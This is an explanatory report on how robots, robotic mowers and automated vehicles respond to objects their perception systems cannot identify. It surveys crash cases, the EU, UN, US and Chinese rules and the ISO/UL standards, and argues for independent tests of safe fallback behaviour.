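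In *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level* (2021), hedgehog researcher Sophie Lund Rasmussen and colleagues ran 18 models of robotic mower at hedgehog carcasses. Every model had to touch a carcass to detect it. None detected young hedgehogs weighing less than 200 grams. Some models badly damaged the carcasses, while others consistently did no damage. Mowers with pivoting blades, skid plates or front-wheel drive tended to be safer.

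In a second round of carcass tests, reported in *Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs and Designing a Safety Test* (2024), Rasmussen and colleagues again found that the mowers almost always had to touch a carcass to detect it. Taller carcasses were less likely to be damaged. This time, however, the technical features the researchers examined made no clear difference to the risk of injury. The earlier finding about safer designs therefore did not hold even among lawn mowers, which is a reason to test each model instead of inferring its safety from its features.

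The researchers also sent a mower with its blades disabled towards 50 live hedgehogs to see how they would behave. The hedgehogs positioned themselves in seven different ways. The team used the results to design a standard test, and has worked on hedgehog dummies so that manufacturers won't need carcasses.

A robot mower's bump sensor can protect a hedgehog without identifying it, because the sensor reacts to any object that pushes back hard enough. A small hedgehog may not push back hard enough, so the blades can reach it before the sensor reacts. Class-agnostic protection is reliable only for objects at least as large and firm as the smallest and softest ones its designers planned for. A laser scanner set up to detect legs has the same limit and may miss a hand on the floor.

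Some local authorities protect hedgehogs by limiting when robotic mowers can run. Cologne, in Germany, banned the mowers at night in 2024 because hedgehogs are mostly nocturnal. The rule requires no change to the machines, but it doesn't protect hedgehogs that are out during the day. A factory can similarly keep people out while a robot works, but nobody can clear a public road of everything a car might not recognise.

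### Which lessons carry over

The most general lesson is that a behaviour tied to a label fails when the label is wrong. In Tempe, the label was "other", and the car treated a walking woman as stationary. In 2019, an experimental passenger drone made by Aurora Flight Sciences crashed in Virginia because it mislabelled its own state. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, strong vibrations caused the autopilot to falsely detect a landing, switch to "ground" mode and slow the rotors while the aircraft was still in the air.

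The aircraft carried a radar altimeter that could have measured its height, but the autopilot didn't use it to detect the ground in that test. As with the Tempe car, the software acted on a label without checking it against other available information. A car and an aircraft have little else in common, so the lesson is more likely to apply to other robots too.

Every robot with an "other" class also needs a safe behaviour for the objects in it, but that behaviour has to suit the robot. A warehouse truck can stop, while a car may need to slow down early and a humanoid may need to finish its step and stand. A drone may have to climb or turn away before it looks for a place to land, so the truck's rule of stopping would not suit it.

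The fallback should also rely as little as possible on whatever has just failed. The four-legged robot in the PROOF study meets this condition because it can walk without its camera. The MK30 doesn't fully meet it, because it needs its perception system to land.

Such lessons carry over between robots and still lead to specific questions that an engineer can ask about any of them. Uber, for example, could have checked before the crash in Tempe how its car predicted the movement of an unidentified object, and whether it discarded that object's past positions when the label changed.

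Numbers such as alarm thresholds, detector scores, safe margins and acceptable rates of false stops hold only for the conditions in which they were measured. Formulas carry over better, as long as engineers measure the inputs again. The same stopping-distance formula works for a truck and a car, but a humanoid's stopping time depends on which foot is in the air.

### Do industries learn from each other?

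Some ideas have moved between industries. Sun and colleagues borrowed the "minimal risk condition" from cars and redefined it for a humanoid as standing upright with both feet on the ground. Ding and colleagues took the method for placing a light barrier around a fixed machine and adapted it to one that can walk towards the barrier. Both groups kept the idea but had to work out again what it required.

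Examples of one industry adopting lessons from another's accidents are harder to find. *We Deliver the Promise of Autonomy* (Fratrik and Nneji, 2020) is an October 2020 presentation to a partnership on mine automation about UL 4600, a US standard for assessing the safety cases of self-driving vehicles. Its slides list supporters in the car, insurance and freight industries, but no mining company. Offering the standard to the mining industry is much weaker evidence that lessons carry over than a mine using it would be. The slides also announced separate standards for heavy trucks and drones, which suggests that the standard's developers did not expect the version for cars to fit every vehicle.

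Troubitsyna and colleagues call learning across industries desirable but difficult. Even companies that build the same kind of machine can repeat each other's mistakes. In December 2024, more than five years after the Aurora crash, two of Amazon's MK30 drones crashed during tests in Oregon. According to SupplyChainBrain's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes*, the drones' software had wrongly registered that they were on the ground and shut off the propellers. The previous model had backup sensors to confirm a landing, but Amazon had removed them from the MK30.

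## What do standards and regulations require now?

Current rules for robots rarely mention the categories a perception system can recognize. Some require a machine to stop for anything that enters a zone around it. The rules for automated cars require a response to any relevant object, but leave the manufacturer to choose the response and argue that it is safe enough.

Regulations are law, while standards are voluntary unless a law, a customer or an insurer requires a company to follow one. In the EU, a machine built to a "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) sell their standards, and for most of them offer only a summary and the opening pages for free.

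| Instrument | Legal force | Covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Binding | Fully automated road vehicles |
| UN Regulation 185 | Not yet in force | Automated road vehicles |
| Global Technical Regulation 26 | Binds only through national law | Automated road vehicles |
| GB 44721:2026 | Binding in China from July 2027 | Automated road vehicles |
| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Road vehicles |
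| UL 4600 | Voluntary | Vehicles that drive without supervision |
| ISO 10218 | Voluntary, harmonised in the EU | Industrial robots |
| ISO 3691-4 | Voluntary | Driverless industrial trucks |
| ISO 13482 | Voluntary | Personal care and service robots |
| IEC TS 62998 | Voluntary | Sensors that protect people |
| ISO/CD 25785-1 | Draft | Industrial robots that need power to stay upright |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Binding from January 2027 | Most robots other than road vehicles and aircraft |

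### Driverless vehicles in the EU

The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles. It covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or along a fixed route, and cars that park themselves. Within the conditions it is designed to operate in, an approved vehicle must "detect and respond appropriately to objects and events relevant for the DDT" (dynamic driving task, the moment-to-moment work of driving).

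The regulation gives examples, including pedestrians, road works, emergency vehicles and "obstacles (e.g. debris, lost cargo)", and makes clear that the list is not complete. A mattress that has fallen off a van is lost cargo. A loose horse is not among the examples, but one standing in the lane is plainly relevant to driving. The duty also applies to the object itself, whatever label the software gives it, so a car that labels a mattress as a vehicle must still respond appropriately to a mattress.

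The wording for emergencies is more specific. The vehicle must detect the risk of hitting a road user or "a suddenly appearing obstacle (debris, lost load)", and must brake or steer by itself to avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions. Uber's software in Tempe would probably not have met this requirement, because it suppressed hard braking and left emergencies to the operator. But the regulation applies to the approval of finished driverless vehicles, not to tests of prototypes with someone at the wheel.

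The critical scenarios that the regulation covers include "unexpected conditions with an exceptionally low probability of occurrence", so rarity alone does not excuse a manufacturer that never thought of mattresses. The most natural reading of "reasonably foreseeable" matches the House of Lords' reasoning about the paraffin lamps in Edinburgh, and requires a manufacturer to expect some object in the road but not to predict which one.

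### Why an unidentified object does not trigger a fallback

The EU regulation requires a minimal risk manoeuvre when a vehicle reaches the edge of its ODD, when a failure prevents it from driving, and after a crash. Passengers can also request one. The vehicle should normally brake at no more than 4 m/s² and stop in the safest possible place. Stopping from 20 m/s within that braking limit takes at least 50 metres.

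An unmodelled object fits none of these triggers. The ODD conditions a vehicle must recognise include rain, fog, light, lane markings and road type, but not kinds of object. Labelling a mattress as a vehicle does not count as a classifier failure either, because the regulation defines a failure as the result of a fault.

Suppose a car detects a grey shape 100 metres ahead and cannot tell whether it is plastic sheeting or concrete. The car must respond appropriately, which could mean slowing down, changing lanes or asking a remote worker. It might also mean driving on until the shape becomes clearer, if the car keeps enough distance to stop.

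This freedom makes sense because the regulation also requires vehicles to avoid disrupting traffic, and a car that stopped whenever its software's confidence was low would disrupt it many times a day.

A manufacturer must also show that its vehicle is free of unreasonable risk. Under the regulation, this means that the overall risk must not be higher than with manually driven vehicles in comparable services. A fleet can meet this test and still handle strange objects badly. Suppose human drivers have ten serious crashes over a certain distance, one of which involves a strange object, while an automated fleet has seven over the same distance, four of which involve strange objects. The fleet passes because it has fewer crashes overall, although it has four times as many involving strange objects. The authority could still object that the vehicles did not respond appropriately, but only if it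 knew what they had hit.

### A stricter rule for car parks

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added rules in March 2026 for automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself to and from a parking space. The car "shall avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles" that cross, cut into or lie in its path. This duty has no exception for unforeseeable collisions.

It is realistic only because the cars may not exceed 30 km/h. A car that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² can stop from that speed in about 7.5 metres.

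The parking rules also sort objects by whether they can move and whether they are moving. A permanent object cannot be moved, a static object could move but is currently still, and a dynamic object is moving. A car can tell whether an object is moving without recognizing it, but it may need to recognize a stationary object to judge whether that object could move.

A weak point of the tests is that the manufacturer specifies the "smallest relevant object", meaning the smallest vulnerable road user that the parking system can detect and react to. Testers place this object around the car before it sets off, then behind bends, on ramps and in parking spaces. The car must stop for it and continue once it is gone. If the manufacturer chose an object the size of a standing toddler, these tests would not show whether the car could detect a toddler lying down. The approval authority can demand extra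 tests, and the duty to avoid all collisions still applies whatever size the manufacturer chose.

The EU limits driverless vehicles approved under its small-series scheme to 1,500 registrations per type each year. The Commission has begun to lift that limit, first for valet parking.

### What the UN adopted in June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted two sets of requirements for automated driving, each under a different treaty. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, it covers cars, vans, lorries, buses and some light vehicles. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States and China, which have not joined the 1958 agreement.

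In a treaty notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object to Regulation 185. Unless more than a fifth of the agreement's members object, the regulation will enter into force at the end of January 2027, except for countries that object or choose not to apply it yet. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules would take effect in about a month, which was wrong for Regulation 185.

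Global Technical Regulation 26 has no direct legal force. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) describes a process in which each country is expected to begin bringing some or all of it into national law, and to explain in writing if it cannot. The law firm Sidley Austin thinks the United States will almost certainly not adopt the text.

The draft global regulation's requirement on objects closely resembles the EU's. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft required a system to "detect and respond to objects and events relevant to its performance" of the driving task. The system's driving must not cause a collision, and it must try to reduce the severity of any collision it cannot avoid. This last duty rules out Uber's practice of slowing only gradually once a crash was unavoidable.

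A guidance document for Regulation 185 gives an open-ended list of examples of "safety-relevant objects", as the EU does. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal to name children and animals among the examples, because neither can be expected to respond predictably to traffic rules or a vehicle's signals. An annex to the draft regulation already described animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists.

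Negotiators have found it harder to decide how far such duties extend. At a May 2026 meeting, experts discussed whether the legal term "other road user" should include animals. Some asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Regulators who use an open list don't have to name every object, but somebody still has to decide which objects matter.

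The UN rules also have a fallback, which ends in a "mitigated risk condition". GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises a British paper from September that lists collisions, faults, remote termination, leaving the ODD, and a user's failure to take over as reasons for entering this condition. The list does not include unidentified objects. The British paper also raises open questions about how to define the condition and assess its risk. A separate British paper suggests that new requirements may be needed for vehicles that expect remote help and don't get it, as happened in the San Francisco power cut.

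The draft global regulation required the vehicle to remain stationary after a crash unless a road safety agent directed otherwise. A rule like this would have kept the Cruise car from dragging the woman beneath it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers in the United States, objected that the rule assumes help will arrive quickly.

### Who judges whether the response is good enough?

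The UN rules contain few pass-or-fail tests. Instead, a manufacturer submits a safety case, which the authorities review, and then monitors its vehicles in use. The draft global regulation's overall standard was driving "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver".

Consumer advocates and the car industry both complain that nobody knows how to measure this. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, wants objective criteria and an independent review of each safety case, and warns that safety cases could otherwise become "unreviewed self-attestations". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wants the absolute ban on causing collisions softened to a ban on unreasonable risk, because sensors can be blocked and cars need room to stop. It also argues that a duty to cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations, without saying how many are enough, creates "an infinite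 test space".

That last complaint is accurate. No finite set of tests can cover every object a car might meet. But a reviewer can find a bad general rule, such as the Tempe software's assumption that "other" objects stand still, without testing every object.

In a 2024 survey by Consumer Reports, 79% of American adults supported a "vision test" to check that automated vehicles detect and respond to people, vehicles and objects as well as a human driver would. Such a test could catch a car that misses pedestrians, but if developers knew the test objects in advance, they could add them to the label set, and the test would no longer measure how the car handles objects without a label.

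Some newer cars use a single neural network for everything from sensing to steering, and may have no explicit label set. According to GlobalAutoRegs, governments and companies consulted by Japan generally thought the framework of Regulation 185 could apply to such systems, though the handling of unknown scenarios is still under discussion. A duty to respond to relevant objects can apply to these cars as it stands, unlike a rule about what to do with an "other" class.

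### The United States and China

The United States has no federal regulation on how automated vehicles must drive. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA investigates defects afterwards. Sidley points out that federal law requires these standards to be specific and objective. A requirement to "respond appropriately" would be hard to turn into such a standard, because two competent testers could disagree about whether a car had passed.

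NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and plans to accept comments until 31 July 2027. The new version may include chapters on work zones, emergency responders and the system's capabilities. None of these is specifically about unidentified objects, though the chapter on capabilities could cover them.

China's binding standard, GB 44721:2026, will apply to new types of vehicle from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It covers Level 3 systems, which can ask a person to take over, and Level 4 systems, which don't need a person to take over within their operational design domain. If the person in a Level 3 vehicle doesn't take over, the vehicle must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), China's representative told the UN working group that the national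 rules built on the draft global regulation and added more detail. The Chinese rules may therefore contain a similar duty to respond to relevant objects.

### How ISO 21448 deals with the unknown

ISO 21448, published in 2022, is the main standard on SOTIF. It covers road vehicles whose safety depends on interpreting their surroundings correctly, from driver assistance to full automation. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them:

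| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A car parked at the kerb | A pedestrian in dark clothes at night |
| Unknown | A strange object that the car would pass safely | A strange object that the car would hit |

The bottom row has no specific examples because a scenario is no longer unknown once a developer has written it down.

For a known hazard, the developer tests the scenario and changes the design until the risk is acceptable. The change might be a better sensor, a narrower ODD or a more cautious response. For unknown hazards, the developer must search by driving on real roads, running varied simulations and studying reports from vehicles in use. Each hazard found this way becomes a known one. The developer must then argue that the risk from the remaining unknown hazards is acceptably low. The standard sets no universal limit for that risk and prescribes no particular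 response to an unfamiliar object.

Supporting such an argument takes a great deal of driving. If a fleet drives n kilometres without a dangerous event, its developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ n per kilometre. At that rate, the chance of seeing none would be e⁻³, or about 5%. To show that dangerous events happen less than once in 100 million kilometres, the fleet would need to drive 300 million kilometres without one. A thousand cars each driving 300 kilometres a day would take 1,000 days, and a major software update could make the earlier results unreliable.

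Finding hazards one at a time also works badly when there are many rare ones. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of object that a car would hit, and it meets each kind once in 100 million kilometres. Together they would cause a crash every 100,000 kilometres. A million kilometres of testing would reveal about ten of them, and fixing all ten would cut the crash rate by only 1%. Slowing down for any unidentified object in the car's path might deal with most of the thousand, but would cause false stops. ISO 21448 permits this design but does not require it.

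ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on AI in road vehicles. ISO can issue a PAS, or publicly available specification, faster than a full standard. This one covers errors in an AI component's output, including those that come from gaps in its training data, such as a missing category. It also covers how to argue that the component is safe enough. As with ISO 21448, the developer has to deal with the risk from a missing category but can choose how.

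### What UL 4600 adds

UL 4600, the US standard for the safety cases of self-driving vehicles, first appeared in 2020. It contains long lists of hazards and common mistakes, and the developer has to address each item or explain why it doesn't apply. It sets no minimum score and requires no particular sensor or manoeuvre.

Of the road standards, UL 4600 comes closest to dealing with label sets directly. The developer's safety case must argue that the perception system's categories suit the operational design domain (ODD), and that the vehicle is still acceptably safe when it meets something those categories don't cover.

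Such an argument would have required Uber to justify its rule for "other" objects in writing, though an assessor would still have had to question it. A safety case can also be wrong about how often strange objects appear, so UL 4600 requires developers to keep checking the case's assumptions against what happens in use.

### Factories and warehouses

Standards for industrial machines mostly avoid the problem of categories by protecting people without identifying them. ISO 10218, which has one part for industrial robots and another for the cells they work in, relies on safeguards such as fences, light barriers and protective fields. The 2025 edition also added the rules on speed and separation monitoring that ISO had published separately in ISO/TS 15066. The EU harmonised the standard in September 2026.

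ISO 10218 excludes many kinds of robot, including medical, military, underwater, flying and space robots, consumer products, and service robots used by the public. It also deals mainly with hazards to people, so it gives a robot arm's maker little reason to prevent the arm from crushing a misplaced crate if doing so endangers no one.

ISO 3691-4 requires driverless industrial trucks to detect people in their path and stop before a rigid part of the truck hits them. Testers use two cylinders in place of a person. One, 200 mm in diameter and 600 mm long, lies across the truck's path. The other, 70 mm in diameter and 400 mm tall, stands upright like a leg. A truck that stopped only for things it recognised as human could fail this test, because a plain cylinder has no face, clothes or gait.

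A truck can pass the cylinder test and still hit a low pallet or a raised forklift blade. The standard also doesn't cover trucks in public places.

IEC TS 62998 covers sensors, including cameras, radar and lidar. It is a technical specification, which requires less formal agreement than an international standard. A sensor's maker has to state what the sensor can detect and how reliably it does so in conditions such as rain and fog. Describing detectable objects by physical properties such as size and reflectivity is better than naming types of object, because unfamiliar objects have those properties too. But an object outside the stated limits, such as a clean sheet of glass, may still go undetected.

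### Homes, public places and humanoids

The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, such as those that fetch things around the home or carry a person. ISO has been revising it to cover service robots more broadly. The 2014 edition excludes flying robots and any that travel faster than 20 km/h. It mainly covers harm to people but also includes pets and property where appropriate, so it applies to many more objects than a standard that protects only people.

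It also covers harm from a robot's own wrong decisions, which could include mistaking one object for another. The maker must reduce that risk to an acceptable level and can do so by, for example, limiting the robot's tasks or improving its recognition. Mistaking a sleeping cat for a cushion would clearly be a problem under this standard, whereas ISO 3691-4 has no test for cats.

ISO is still drafting a standard for humanoids, ISO/CD 25785-1. It is a committee draft, so it isn't binding and can change substantially before publication. Until ISO finishes it, makers of humanoids have to adapt standards written mainly for machines that stay upright when switched off.

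The EU's Machinery Regulation, which will apply from 20 January 2027, is the broadest binding law for robots other than road vehicles. It requires autonomous mobile machinery either to work in an enclosed, protected zone or to detect people, domestic animals and any other obstacle that could create a danger. "Any other obstacle" includes objects the robot has no category for. The regulation also requires an independent body to assess certain safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving" behaviour. It is less clear whether this requirement covers a network that stops learning before the manufacturer sells it.

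### Three approaches

These instruments use three main approaches, and some of them use more than one:

| Approach | Where it appears | What the robot or its maker must do | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop for anything | ISO 3691-4, many safeguards under ISO 10218 | Stop when something enters a zone | Objects the sensor misses, and robots that cannot safely stop |
| Respond to an open list of objects | EU Regulation 2022/1426, UN Regulation 185, EU Machinery Regulation | Detect any relevant object, then avoid the danger | Someone must decide what is relevant and what response is adequate |
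| Argue the matter in a safety case | UL 4600, ISO 21448, UN Regulation 185 | Show that the remaining risk is acceptable | The argument may rest on a false assumption that no reviewer notices |

None of these standards clearly covers pavement delivery robots. They meet too many members of the public for ISO 3691-4, and they are generally not cars, vans or any of the other vehicles in UN Regulation 185. ISO wrote the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 for personal care robots. The Machinery Regulation will probably cover delivery robots in the EU, but elsewhere their makers may have to rely on local permits and borrow from several standards.

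Humanoids and drones don't fit the first approach because they cannot simply stop and switch off. Delivery drones come under aviation law, and none of the standards or regulations above is written for them. Robotic lawn mowers have their own standard, but its tests don't include hedgehogs.

A robot can also move from one set of rules to another. Inside a warehouse, ISO 3691-4 requires a driverless truck to stop for a cylinder the width of a leg. If the truck drives out across a public car park, the standard no longer covers it. The EU's valet parking rules would not apply there either, unless the truck was a type-approved road vehicle parking itself.

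## Should standards require a safe fallback for unmodelled objects?

Standards should require a safe response to objects that a robot cannot identify, but not the same manoeuvre from every robot. Under most current rules, the maker chooses the response and argues that it is safe enough. A requirement would protect people better if someone other than the maker tested the robot and counted false stops as well as missed objects.

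### Four forms a requirement could take

A standard could, for example, require a robot to treat any unidentified object as able to move into its path, and to remain able to avoid the object if it did. The robot would not have to stop for a mattress on the verge, but it could not assume that the mattress would stay there.

A performance test would not prescribe a specific behaviour. A tester would block the robot's path with objects that the maker had not seen, and the robot could pass by slowing, stopping or steering around them.

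Another option is to require the maker to argue in its safety case, with evidence, that its robot is acceptably safe around objects outside its label set. UL 4600 already includes this requirement, but companies follow that standard voluntarily.

A standard could also require a maker to tell the regulator and fix the whole fleet if one of its robots mishandled an unmodelled object in service. A regulator could combine this requirement with any of the other forms.

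### Why require anything?

The argument for a requirement is that no label set is complete, makers know this in advance, and bystanders never accepted the risk.

Engineers broadly agree that it is impossible to list everything a robot might encounter. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) notes that even in simple surroundings, an automated vehicle must cope with things nobody has tested it against, and that this is considerably more likely in cities. Madala and Do, in *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles*, say that engineers cannot identify every unknown.

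Makers of autonomous vehicles have had plenty of warning about unusual hazards. UL 4600 lists hazards ranging from lightning striking a moving car to black tyre treads on a freshly paved black road, according to Mobility Engineering Tech's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. The panel that approved the standard in 2020 included experts from Uber, Argo AI and Aurora.

Brooks (2026), director of the Center for Auto Safety, an American consumer group, made the argument about consent to a House subcommittee, describing innocent people "killed by an experiment for which they did not volunteer". Pedestrians never agreed to share the road with human drivers either, but those drivers have to pass a test, usually including an eyesight check, before they may drive alone. The lack of consent is therefore a good reason to make robots pass some independent check too. The check should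 cover unmodelled objects because makers already know that their robots will meet them.

### Koopman and Widen's case for constraints

Carmakers usually list the hazards a vehicle might face, estimate the risk of each, and reduce each risk until none is unreasonable. Koopman and Widen argue that this method does not suit an open world, which may contain a huge number of hazards that are each very rare.

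Each of these hazards can look acceptable by itself, but together they can cause many crashes, as in the earlier example of 1,000 kinds of object. Koopman and Widen point out that ISO 26262, the main standard on vehicle malfunctions, does not explicitly require anyone to add up the risks.

The software may also fail to detect that something is unfamiliar. If its training data contained too few people in yellow clothes, it might not recognise a construction worker in yellow as someone directing traffic, or even as a person. It might also classify the yellow tape around an emergency scene as a harmless strip of plastic, which is accurate, but the car would miss the instruction to keep out.

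Koopman and Widen propose defining acceptable safety as meeting a set of constraints, which are limits that regulators, the public or other affected people place on the system. Low overall risk would usually be one of them, but there would be others. For example, a robotaxi might have to leave the traffic lanes whenever a fire engine with its lights on is nearby, even if the software calculates no risk of a collision.

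They also remove the phrase "in a given environment" from the definition of a safety case. Under the usual definition, a maker only has to argue that its robot is safe in the conditions it was designed for. Under the new one, the maker must also show that the robot responds acceptably outside those conditions.

Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look at Redefining Safety*, compares the absence of unreasonable risk to food that is merely non-toxic, when people would rather eat food that is edible.

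Koopman and Widen do not propose a specific rule for unidentified objects, but one would fit easily. "Never rely on an unidentified object staying still" would cover mattresses, horses and things nobody has thought of. However, constraints can conflict. If a car in a narrow street has an unidentified shape ahead and an ambulance behind, it may break one constraint by driving on and another by stopping. Deciding which constraint matters more means estimating probabilities and harms again.

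### Would a prescribed behaviour cause too many false stops?

The most serious objection to prescribing a behaviour is that unnecessary stops also hurt people. Koopman and Widen themselves list sudden braking and stops in live lanes among the harms robotaxis cause. At a congressional hearing in January 2026, Representative Lori Trahan asked for more data on "unexpected stoppages and how they affect first responders", Smart Cities Dive reported.

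But a robot can treat an object as able to move without stopping for it. Suppose a car reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s². If an object beside the road starts moving while the car is still far away, the car can stop. If the car is very close, it will pass before the object reaches its path. The car needs to slow in advance only if the object could enter its path in the time the car takes to cover its own stopping distance:

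| Car's speed | Slow for objects within (accelerating at 2 m/s²) | Slow for objects within (accelerating at 5 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s | 0.8 m | 1.9 m |
| 13 m/s | 1.5 m | 3.8 m |
| 20 m/s | 3.0 m | 7.5 m |

These distances are measured from the edge of the car's path, assume the object starts from rest, and include no safety margin. A rule based on the lower acceleration would rarely slow the car on a wide road, but one based on the higher acceleration would slow a car travelling at 13 m/s on a narrow street for every unidentified bin bag on the kerb.

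The objection is therefore much weaker against a rule about what the robot may assume than against a rule to stop for anything unidentified. How often a rule about assumptions slows a car unnecessarily depends on the acceleration the standard specifies, so regulators would need data on the effect of each value.

### Would one rule suit every robot?

A warehouse truck can stop almost anywhere, but a drone cannot, and a humanoid may have to finish its step first. Standards bodies also avoid prescribing designs because the technology changes quickly. Koopman, the lead technical contributor to UL 4600, told Mobility Engineering Tech, "We're not standardizing the product," and the standard instead covers the safety case.

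The best reply is that one general standard could forbid all robots from assuming that an unidentified object will stay still, while the standard for each kind of machine specified how to respond. ISO 3691-4, which covers driverless industrial trucks, could keep its requirement that they stop for a test cylinder, and a future standard for humanoids could require them to come to a stable standing position.

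A badly written rule could still lock makers into one design. If it specified how software must treat its "other" class, a maker might have to keep that class even after finding a better method, and the rule would make no sense for a neural network without explicit labels. Consumer Reports (2026) notes that US vehicle safety standards avoid this problem by setting performance requirements, which specify what a car must achieve but not how to build it.

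### Could makers avoid the rule by labelling everything?

A rule that applies only to "unidentified" objects rewards a maker whose software rarely labels anything unidentified. Suppose the rule applies whenever the highest category probability is below 0.7. The mattress in the first section scored 0.63 for "vehicle", so the rule would apply to it. If the maker lowered the threshold to 0.6, the mattress would count as a vehicle and the rule would no longer apply.

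The maker might lower the threshold to reduce false alarms rather than to cheat. But Koopman and Widen warn that companies concerned mainly with compliance have a strong incentive to interpret definitions in the way that costs them least.

Regulators could close this loophole by basing the requirement on the real object instead of the label the software gives it. A tester can put a mattress in the road and watch what the car does, however the software classifies the mattress. This is a strong reason to prefer a performance test, or at least to use one to check a prescribed behaviour.

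### Do good overall results make a rule unnecessary?

Makers can argue that regulators should judge results, and that the results are already good. Peña (2026), Waymo's chief safety officer, reports in *Written Testimony* that Waymo's cars have a tenth as many crashes causing serious injury or death as human drivers would over the same distance. Farrah (2026), in *Testimony of Jeff Farrah*, gives figures for San Francisco of 0.87 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 8.04 for human drivers. Farrah heads the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, whose members include Waymo and Zoox.

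On those figures, a million miles of passenger travel by Waymo instead of with a human driver prevents about seven injury crashes. A rule that stopped robotaxis from driving those miles would have to prevent at least as many to avoid increasing injury crashes overall. The calculation assumes the passengers would otherwise have gone by car, but Koopman and Widen point out that some would have used public transport, which is much safer.

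A good average can also hide harm to a particular group. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) argues that being "safer than a human driver" is not enough, partly because total risk can fall while some people face more of it. In their other paper, Koopman and Widen imagine total road deaths halving while pedestrian deaths double. Farrah puts US road deaths in 2024 at just over 39,000, including an estimated 7,148 pedestrians. With those changes, about 19,500 people would die, including about 14,300 pedestrians. Pedestrians' share of deaths would rise from 18% to 73%, but this would count as a success under a rule that considered only total deaths.

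In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman warned that every software update could invalidate earlier experience, and that companies have an incentive to choose a human baseline that makes their vehicles look good.

Waymo's record is a good reason to reject a rule that would take its fleet off the road, but a much weaker reason to reject one that would make cars slow down slightly near objects they can't categorize.

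### Makers want a safety case, and their critics want a test

Farrah and Peña both support a federal law that would require makers to write a safety case. Under Farrah's proposal, a maker would provide the safety case to regulators "upon request" and explain how its system meets a list of competencies. The list includes responding to "relevant road users" but does not mention unidentified objects. A mattress, for example, is not a road user, though the maker's duty to show that its system can perform the entire driving task might cover it.

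Brooks objects that a safety case is like a quiz that companies "write themselves, grade themselves, and never have to turn in". He wants mandatory minimum performance standards, including a "vision test". Consumer Reports also supports enforceable standards, even under a law that relies mainly on safety cases.

Whether standards require a safe fallback would matter more if Congress passed the SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February 2026. According to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, the Act would stop states from banning the sale of an automated driving system if its maker had developed a safety case that met the Act's requirements. A company could therefore gain this protection before any regulator had read its safety case.

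Outside review would answer much of this criticism. Peña reports that TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, audited Waymo's safety case programme and found that it followed industry standards. The audit is useful evidence about how Waymo builds its argument, but it does not show how the cars would respond to a loose horse. UL 4600 lets a company use its own employee as the assessor, although Koopman encourages companies to hire an outsider.

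The UN's regulators chose safety cases combined with in-service monitoring. The FIA, which represents motoring clubs around the world, called this a beginning in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) and urged regulators to revise the rules as evidence from the road accumulates.

### What 300 unseen objects would prove

Suppose a robot safely handles 300 test objects that its maker has never seen. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of passing all 300 tests is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 1%, so the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. As with kilometres driven, this upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of objects.

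| Unseen objects, no failures | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Chance that a robot with a 0.2% failure rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 94% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 55% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The last column shows a drawback of requiring zero failures. A robot that fails on one object in 500 has a failure rate one-fifth of the 1% target, but it would still fail the 300-object test almost half the time. A 473-object test that allows one failure gives the same 1% bound, and that robot would pass it about 76% of the time.

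A 1% failure rate may also be too high. If each car in a fleet of 4,488, the size of Waymo's in November 2026, met one dangerous unmodelled object a month, the fleet could mishandle about 540 of them a year. A maker could hardly call these failures rare, though not all of them would injure someone.

The 1% bound on the failure rate holds only if the test objects resemble the ones the robot will meet. Suppose a tester uses large, solid objects, but a tenth of the strange objects on real roads are low or soft, and the robot misses all of those. It could pass all 300 tests and still fail on at least 10% of the strange objects it meets in use. Repeating a test also adds no evidence if the robot always does the same thing with a given object. In that case, showing it 30 objects ten times each gives a bound of 9.5%, not 1%.

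Nobody has a complete list of strange objects to sample fairly from. A tester could start with debris reports, insurance claims and objects that fleets have already met, then add invented ones. The sample would still depend on the tester's judgement about what the robot might meet, so a safety case should not present the 1% figure as a measured fact about the road.

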